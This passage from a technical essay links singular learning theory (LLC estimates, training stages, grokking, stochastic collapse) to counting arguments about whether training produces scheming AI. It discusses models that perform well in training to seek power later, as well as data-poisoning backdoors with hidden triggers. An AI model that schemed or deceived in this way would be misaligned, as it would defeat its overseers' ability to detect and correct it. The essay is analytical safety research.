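Exact LLCs are available only for a few simple models. For other networks, Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take a random walk. Each step follows a noisy gradient, adds more random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back toward $w^*$. The estimate depends on how far the average training loss $L_n$ rises along the walk:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

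With 8,100 examples, $n/\log n$ is 900, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of 9. In a more degenerate region, the walk can go further without raising the loss much, so the estimate is lower.

Lau and colleagues found that the estimator was accurate where they could compare it with theoretical values, and they applied it to linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In ResNet-18, an image network, they found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. The Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on those settings, so the differences must come from the optimiser.

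Estimates for nonlinear networks are much less reliable as absolute numbers. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of the same trained model with different random-walk settings, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. Some of Chen, Lau and colleagues' estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, though the order of the polygons was still correct. Researchers therefore need to keep the settings fixed and compare estimates only with each other.

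Estimates made during training have a further problem, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss and a network that is still training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues respond that their estimates were stable throughout training when they pulled the random walk back strongly enough. This stability shows that the procedure gives consistent numbers, but not that those numbers are the LLCs of nearby solutions.

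### Stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC repeatedly while training two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about three million weights. They divided its training into stages at the points where the estimated LLC briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
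| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This agrees with other evidence that the circuit develops gradually. Training runs with other seeds went through similar stages. Researchers can use the LLC to detect a change before they know what circuit to look for, unlike the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking.

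The match between stages and changes is suggestive, but the researchers chose the boundaries first and then searched many measures for something that changed between them. They also did not show that changes in degeneracy cause new circuits to form, or that new circuits cause degeneracy to change.

The estimated LLC fell during the third stage, which is hard to explain with the usual Bayesian transition, where a better fit comes with a higher LLC. It also fell during two late stages of the second transformer, which learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its context. During those stages, many of the weights that rescale the model's internal signals dropped to zero, so its output no longer depended on many other weights. The model also became worse at handling unusually large inputs. A lower LLC at the same loss would reduce free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that fully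 explaining these stages is still an open problem.

### Memorizing and generalizing solutions

Grokking might be an example of the equal-loss case. If the generalizing solution has a lower LLC than the memorizing one, it should have more posterior probability. This explanation is based on volume, whereas the circuit efficiency account is based on the sizes of the weights.

Cullen and colleagues tested this by training 100 two-layer networks, each with 1,024 neurons that square their signals, on addition modulo 53. The networks soon fitted the training data, and the estimated LLC rose to a peak. It then fell as accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply, even though the estimate used only training data. The total curvature followed a similar path until the networks generalized. After that, curvature increased again while the LLC kept falling, so the two measures can give opposite impressions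 of whether a solution is becoming simpler.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these don't show that the generalizing solution has the lower value, as their explanation of grokking requires. With modulus $p$ and $K$ neurons, a memorizing solution found by training only the output layer has an LLC of at most $pK/2$. The formula for a typical generalizing solution is $K(3p-1)/2$. For the networks in the main experiment, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalizing solution has the higher value.

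The comparison isn't fair, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as fixed while the generalizing formula counts changes to both layers. Cullen and colleagues also note that the generalizing LLC would be lower if the network used fewer distinct neurons. It would fall below 27,136 only if the network used no more than 343 of its 1,024 neurons. But the final LLC estimates increased in proportion to $K$, which is evidence that wide networks don't just reuse a small solution and leave the other neurons unused. The case for a lower LLC after grokking therefore depends on the estimates, which are sensitive to the random walk's settings.

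### When gradient noise traps the weights

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian sampling, so this theory may not apply to them. Cullen and colleagues reply that SGD with a small, constant learning rate can resemble Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. Given enough time, Langevin dynamics visits weight settings in proportion to $e^{-L/T}$, where the temperature $T$ depends on the amount of noise. This has the same form as Bayesian weighting, so a region's volume matters in the same way.

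Real training may not run long enough for this, and barriers can prevent it. SGD's noise also comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it is stronger in some directions than others and can vanish at certain points.

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) shows that uneven noise can trap weights in simpler subnetworks. If a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and threshold are all exactly zero, their gradients are also zero on every example, at least for common types of unit, so SGD can never change them. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Both conditions require exact equalities, so they have zero probability under a continuous initialization distribution.

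Noise can pull the weights towards such states because, near them, it acts like multiplication by a random factor. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 steps the average weight over many runs grows about 130-fold. But a typical run has about 50 steps of each kind, and each pair multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the weight shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size.

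For a single weight $\theta$ with a trap at zero, the condition for attraction is

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0.$$

Here $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss and $D$ is the strength of the noise, which increases with the learning rate and decreases with batch size. If $L''(0)$ is negative, the gradient pushes the weight away from zero, but strong enough noise can pull it back. SGD can therefore settle at a local maximum of the loss, where Langevin dynamics with weak noise would spend very little time.

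In a two-layer linear network, the same effect can stop weak components from growing. In the model that Chen, Kunin and colleagues analyse, noise reduces the typical early growth rate of a component with strength $s$ from $2s$ to $2s-\eta\zeta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\zeta$ is the size of the noise. If $\eta\zeta^2=0.4$, a component with strength 1 still grows, at a rate of 1.6, but one with strength 0.1 shrinks at a rate of 0.2. Without noise, the network would eventually learn the weaker one too. Suppressing weak components can improve generalization if they mostly reflect errors in the training data.

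Larger networks also showed signs of collapse. Chen, Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on images and found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, though changing the batch size had less consistent effects. Keeping the learning rate high after accuracy had levelled off reduced the number further, and test accuracy was higher once the researchers lowered the rate.

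The theorems cover a continuous-time model of SGD that includes its uneven noise but not its discrete steps. This model is still closer to real training than Langevin dynamics is. The theorems don't imply that the resulting functions have zero probability at initialization. Networks close to the collapsed state have a small but positive probability, and they usually give the same answers as the collapsed network on a fixed list of inputs.

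### Motion along solutions and escape from them

Two theorems from 2026 connect the LLC to movement through weight space, but both assume Langevin noise. The first, in Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), is about networks that start with zero loss. As the learning rate approaches zero, their weights can move only along the set of zero-loss solutions. The analysis implies that noise pulls the weights towards parts of this set with a lower LLC.

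The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ from the earlier table shows why. It is zero along two lines. The LLC is 1/2 on the line $w_1=0$, except at the origin, and 1/4 on the line $w_2=0$. Suppose the weights start on the first line at $w_2=1$. The low-loss valley around that line widens towards the origin, and at $w_2=0.1$ it is 100 times as wide as at the start. Random motion tends to carry the weights into the wider part, with an average pull of $2/w_2$ that grows without limit as they approach the origin. They eventually reach the origin, move onto the second line and stay there.

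This could explain why training would reach more degenerate solutions after the loss has stopped falling. However, Larsson derives the form the limiting motion should take without proving that the actual motion converges to it. The analysis also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks generally don't satisfy this because each unit has a sharp bend. Extending the analysis to SGD's uneven noise would need new methods.

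The second theorem covers solutions separated by a barrier. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate the average time that Langevin dynamics takes to escape from one zero-loss region to another. If the lowest route between them rises to a loss of $h$, the average escape time at a low temperature $T$ is approximately

$$C\,T^{\lambda-d/2}\left(\log\frac1T\right)^{m-1}e^{h/T},$$

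where $\lambda$ and $m$ describe the starting region, $d$ is the number of weights and $C$ is a constant that depends on the shapes of the region and the pass.

The weights stay longer in a region with a lower LLC because it has more low-loss volume for them to move through before they escape. If two regions have the same constants and barrier height but one has an LLC lower by 1, the weights stay there $1/T$ times as long. At $T=0.01$ that is 100 times as long, the same effect as raising the barrier by about 0.046. Degeneracy therefore helps keep the weights in a region once they arrive, whether or not that region generalizes well.

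The assumptions are restrictive. The loss must be analytic, each weight must wrap around like an angle, and there must be exactly two separate zero-loss regions with a single ordinary pass between them. The formula gives only an average time, which isn't enough to calculate the chance of escape within a training run of a given length. Wang and Zhu leave SGD's uneven noise to future work. They mention grokking as a possible application, but that would require a loss barrier between the memorizing and generalizing solutions, and Zhang and colleagues' measurements are evidence against one in their transformers.

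## Arguments about deceptive AI that rest on counting

Some arguments about AI risk also predict what training will produce by counting the candidates that fit the training data. They concern scheming, in which an AI model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a human, trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) presented the counting argument earlier, using the term "deceptive alignment" for the behaviour.

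A schemer has to know that it is in training, care about what happens after the period that training rewards, and expect a high score now to bring it or other AIs more power later. During training it can behave like an honest model and earn the same reward. If it does, the training data can't rule it out, and whether training produces a schemer depends on how common schemers are among the models that fit the data and on whether the optimiser favours them.

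### Carlsmith's counting argument

Take a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It could want gold coins, something that nearly always coincides with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible, provided that scoring well now is a good way to gain power.
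3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The strict version goes straight from the third step to the fourth by assuming that training is equally likely to produce each individual model. Carlsmith doubts this. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food.

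Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber non-scheming ones, the imbalance might not matter. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps can only filter out scheming goals if schemers and non-schemers differ in some way that affects training. Carlsmith suggests that they might, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning that could make it slightly worse at its tasks.

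The hazy version of the counting argument is the one Carlsmith finds persuasive, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. It holds that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. This version doesn't turn the count into a probability.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes a related argument formally. It defines the set of goals consistent with the training rewards, assumes that the agent learns one of them, and proves that, in a new situation, the agent will probably avoid being shut down. As with the strict counting argument, this probability depends on how training selects a goal from the set.

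### The overfitting parallel

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, that is, fit the training data but fail on new examples. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, while one that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. On this reasoning, SGD should produce a network that overfits.

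Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute, yet networks trained on this task generalize.

Wider networks usually generalize better in practice, although the overfitting argument implies that they should generalize worse because they can express more bad functions. Peleg and Hein found that this benefit came from SGD and was almost absent under random sampling, so it is evidence about the optimizer as well as evidence that counting functions is a mistake.

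Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. Bertrand's paradox shows that the probabilities this rule gives can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint from the whole disc. Similarly, schemers could be a large majority if we count possible goals but a small minority if we count weight settings.

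Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that it is rare. They also argue that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. But a language model can already respond very differently to two texts that differ by one word, so this bias may not be much of an obstacle to scheming.

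In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) builds on a draft of their essay and says that the counting argument provides approximately no evidence. He had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking that he now describes as irrelevant counting arguments. His claim covers models that are pretrained and then lightly tuned on human feedback, but not systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate assumes training on long real-world tasks, so he and Turner disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

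### Counting weight settings instead of functions

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger replied that a valid argument counts algorithms or weight settings, not functions. Only one straight line passes through a row of points, while infinitely many curves do. But very many programs compute that line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing.

This reply is consistent with the evidence from small networks. Random networks compute some functions far more often than others, and in Mingard and colleagues' digit task, a few tens of functions had most of the posterior probability. Treating all functions that fit the training data as equally likely would have been badly wrong even if SGD sampled the posterior exactly.

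However, the corrected argument requires schemers to occupy more of weight space than honest models. Nobody has shown this, and doing so is much harder than listing more scheming goals than honest ones. Turner agrees that it would be better to estimate this volume, but points out that researchers don't know how to do so for future models and tasks.

Counting weight settings can still give the wrong answer. In Alexander and colleagues' very wide matrix-factorization networks, a correct count at ordinary weight scale would predict overfitting, but gradient descent from tiny starting weights usually generalizes.

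In a 2026 forum exchange, one participant imagined every possible weight setting of an enormous GPT-2-style transformer and guessed that only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent ones would be friendly to humans. The other compared this to DNA. Most sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably not give it legs, yet evolution has often produced intelligent animals with legs. Such a fraction is little help in predicting the result of a search unless one also specifies the search process.

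Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* similarly compares counting arguments to creationist claims that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Creationists calculate the chance of assembling the whole protein at once, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. Developers likewise start from existing models and from data that people wrote. This is a good objection to treating AI development as a random draw from all possible minds, but Carlsmith already assumes that training has narrowed the candidates to models that score well.

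### Whether good generalization counts against scheming

Carlsmith accepts that hazy counting would have given substantial weight to overfitting before anyone had trained a network, but he doesn't think this makes such reasoning worthless. If Bob went golfing in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we still know little about where he ate. To conclude from good generalization that SGD avoids schemers, one has to identify the property SGD favours and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but whether schemers are simpler is disputed, because they can have simpler goals but their plans require extra steps.

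Another reply is that researchers avoided overfitting by learning how to train networks, and they don't yet have equally reliable methods against scheming. This has some support, since the same architecture can generalize much worse when its initial weights are too large. Researchers could also detect overfitting easily by testing on new examples, whereas a schemer would try to pass such tests.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites experimental evidence about goals from Lauro Langosco's group. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, even though many strange rules would also have fitted the new data. Another commenter replied that this doesn't address scheming. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it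 was, so its real goal would be compatible with every training example.

Two of Carlsmith's arguments take into account the path that training follows. In one, a model happens to acquire a long-term goal because that goal produces good results, and it begins to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, a model that already understands its situation has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. SGD then changes the goal to the nearest one that earns the maximum, which may be a scheming goal because there are so many of them. If a city has a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones scattered at random, the nearest to any house is Chinese about 91% of the time. The greater number of Chinese restaurants matters much less if they are all in one distant neighbourhood. Scheming goals may be clustered like this, since a model with short-term aims would need the same kind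 of change to reach any of them.

Carlsmith doubts the nearest-goal argument mainly because SGD takes small steps, each of which has to improve the reward. If a long-term goal earns more reward only once the model also plans around its training, the early gradient may be too weak to follow, as with sparse parities. If partial versions already help, as with staircases, SGD could reach scheming much more easily. A model that has already learned, for other reasons, to plan and to understand its training would also have fewer parts of scheming left to learn.

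Experiments on small networks therefore provide evidence about whether the number of candidates determines their probability, and about how SGD reaches structures with several parts. They do not test the first two premises, because none of those networks had long-term goals or knew that they were in training. Critics challenge these premises on other grounds. Belrose and Pope expect AI systems to consist of many learned habits, with no separate component that could hold almost any goal. Carlsmith questions whether scheming would work, because training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model scores well.

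### Rare among random networks, so unlikely after training?

It is no better to argue the opposite, that training is unlikely to produce schemers because random networks don't scheme. The same reasoning would rule out abilities that trained models already have, such as translating and writing code.

The relevant comparison is among equally capable models. Suppose one random network in $10^{1000}$ is a capable honest model and one in $10^{1003}$ is an equally capable schemer. Schemers would then make up about 0.1% of the capable networks. If the figure for schemers were one in $10^{999}$, they would make up about 91%. No feasible sample of random networks could distinguish these cases, because it would contain no capable networks.

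In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski (2021) suggests that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that random networks contain deceptive agents even before training. If so, a training method that only avoids introducing deception would not be enough.

His reasoning starts from data poisoning. An attacker can add examples to the training data that make a network behave normally until it sees a particular trigger. If training merely selects among subnetworks that exist from the start, the subnetwork with this hidden behaviour must have been one of them. It also fits the ordinary data, so ordinary training might select it too. A comment on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies the strict counting argument to subnetworks, arguing that if training discards every subnetwork with an imperfect score and picks one of the rest at random, it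 should end up with the more numerous kind.

There are several objections to the idea that training selects a ready-made subnetwork. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that the existence of good subnetworks at initialization doesn't imply that SGD will find or focus on them. Poisoned training may also create the hidden behaviour, just as brainwashing could turn a previously harmless person into a killer. In another comment on the summary of Demski's post, someone points out that even a rock "contains" deceptive agents by a loose enough standard, if one views it as a giant mixture of computations.

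*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) doubts that current networks contain even dog-recognizing circuits at initialization. It proposes that the tickets are networks that training could reach through small changes to the starting weights, within the linear approximation that describes lazy training. Demski's argument fits this version better, because the starting weights would then fix in advance the set of functions that training could produce. But the random network doesn't yet compute those functions, even though training could reach them. Networks that perform well in practice also tend to learn new features, which takes them outside the fixed set.

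### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then adjust it, often with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. This later training starts from the pretrained weights, so the relevant base rate is how common a behaviour is in the pretrained model. Pretraining text includes many accounts of people who deceive others, so deceptive behaviour that is absent from random networks might be fairly common in a pretrained model.

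A simple model shows how much this base rate can matter. Suppose that a model chooses between two behaviours and that A earns one unit more reward than B. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $\theta$ its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Policy-gradient training, a basic form of reinforcement learning, adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2.$$

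When $p$ is small, the model rarely tries A and so rarely earns the reward that would reinforce it. Starting from $p_0$, the time until A is as common as B is

$$T=\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

For a rare behaviour, this is roughly $1/p_0$. The table compares it with imitation training, in which the model learns to make examples of A more probable, so that $d\theta/dt=1-p$.

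| Starting probability of A | Time with reward alone | Time with examples of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| One in a million | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

A behaviour's rarity in the starting model seriously hinders training that relies on reward alone, but matters little when the training data demonstrate the behaviour. Intermediate steps that earn some reward could also help the model learn the behaviour sooner, as intermediate steps do for staircase functions.

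Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Belrose and Pope describe this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the pretrained model's probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

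With $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a behaviour's odds by about 22,000. A behaviour that starts at 1% ends at 99.6%, while one that starts at one in a million ends at 2.2%.

Experiments on reasoning give mixed evidence about whether reinforcement learning reaches behaviours that are rare in the starting model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the starting models solved more when each had many attempts. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. *ProRL* (2025), which used longer training and a wider range of tasks, reports that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts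 it had.

The two results may be compatible. In 256 attempts, a behaviour with a 1% probability has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, but a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability has only a 0.03% chance. A behaviour that never appears in those attempts may therefore still have had a starting probability above zero. Longer training also gives the probabilities of rarer solutions more time to grow.

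Scheming differs from solving a problem because a schemer may earn no more reward than an equally capable honest model. Suppose a model initially succeeds honestly 10% of the time, succeeds as part of a scheme 0.1% of the time, and fails otherwise. With the penalty, the best possible result keeps the odds of honest to scheming success at 100:1. Without it, policy-gradient training in a three-behaviour version of the model raises these odds to about 890:1 by the time the total success rate reaches 90%, because training reinforces the more common behaviour more often. This treats the two behaviours as separate, but in a real network they would share many weights, so rewarding honest success could also strengthen the abilities a schemer needs.
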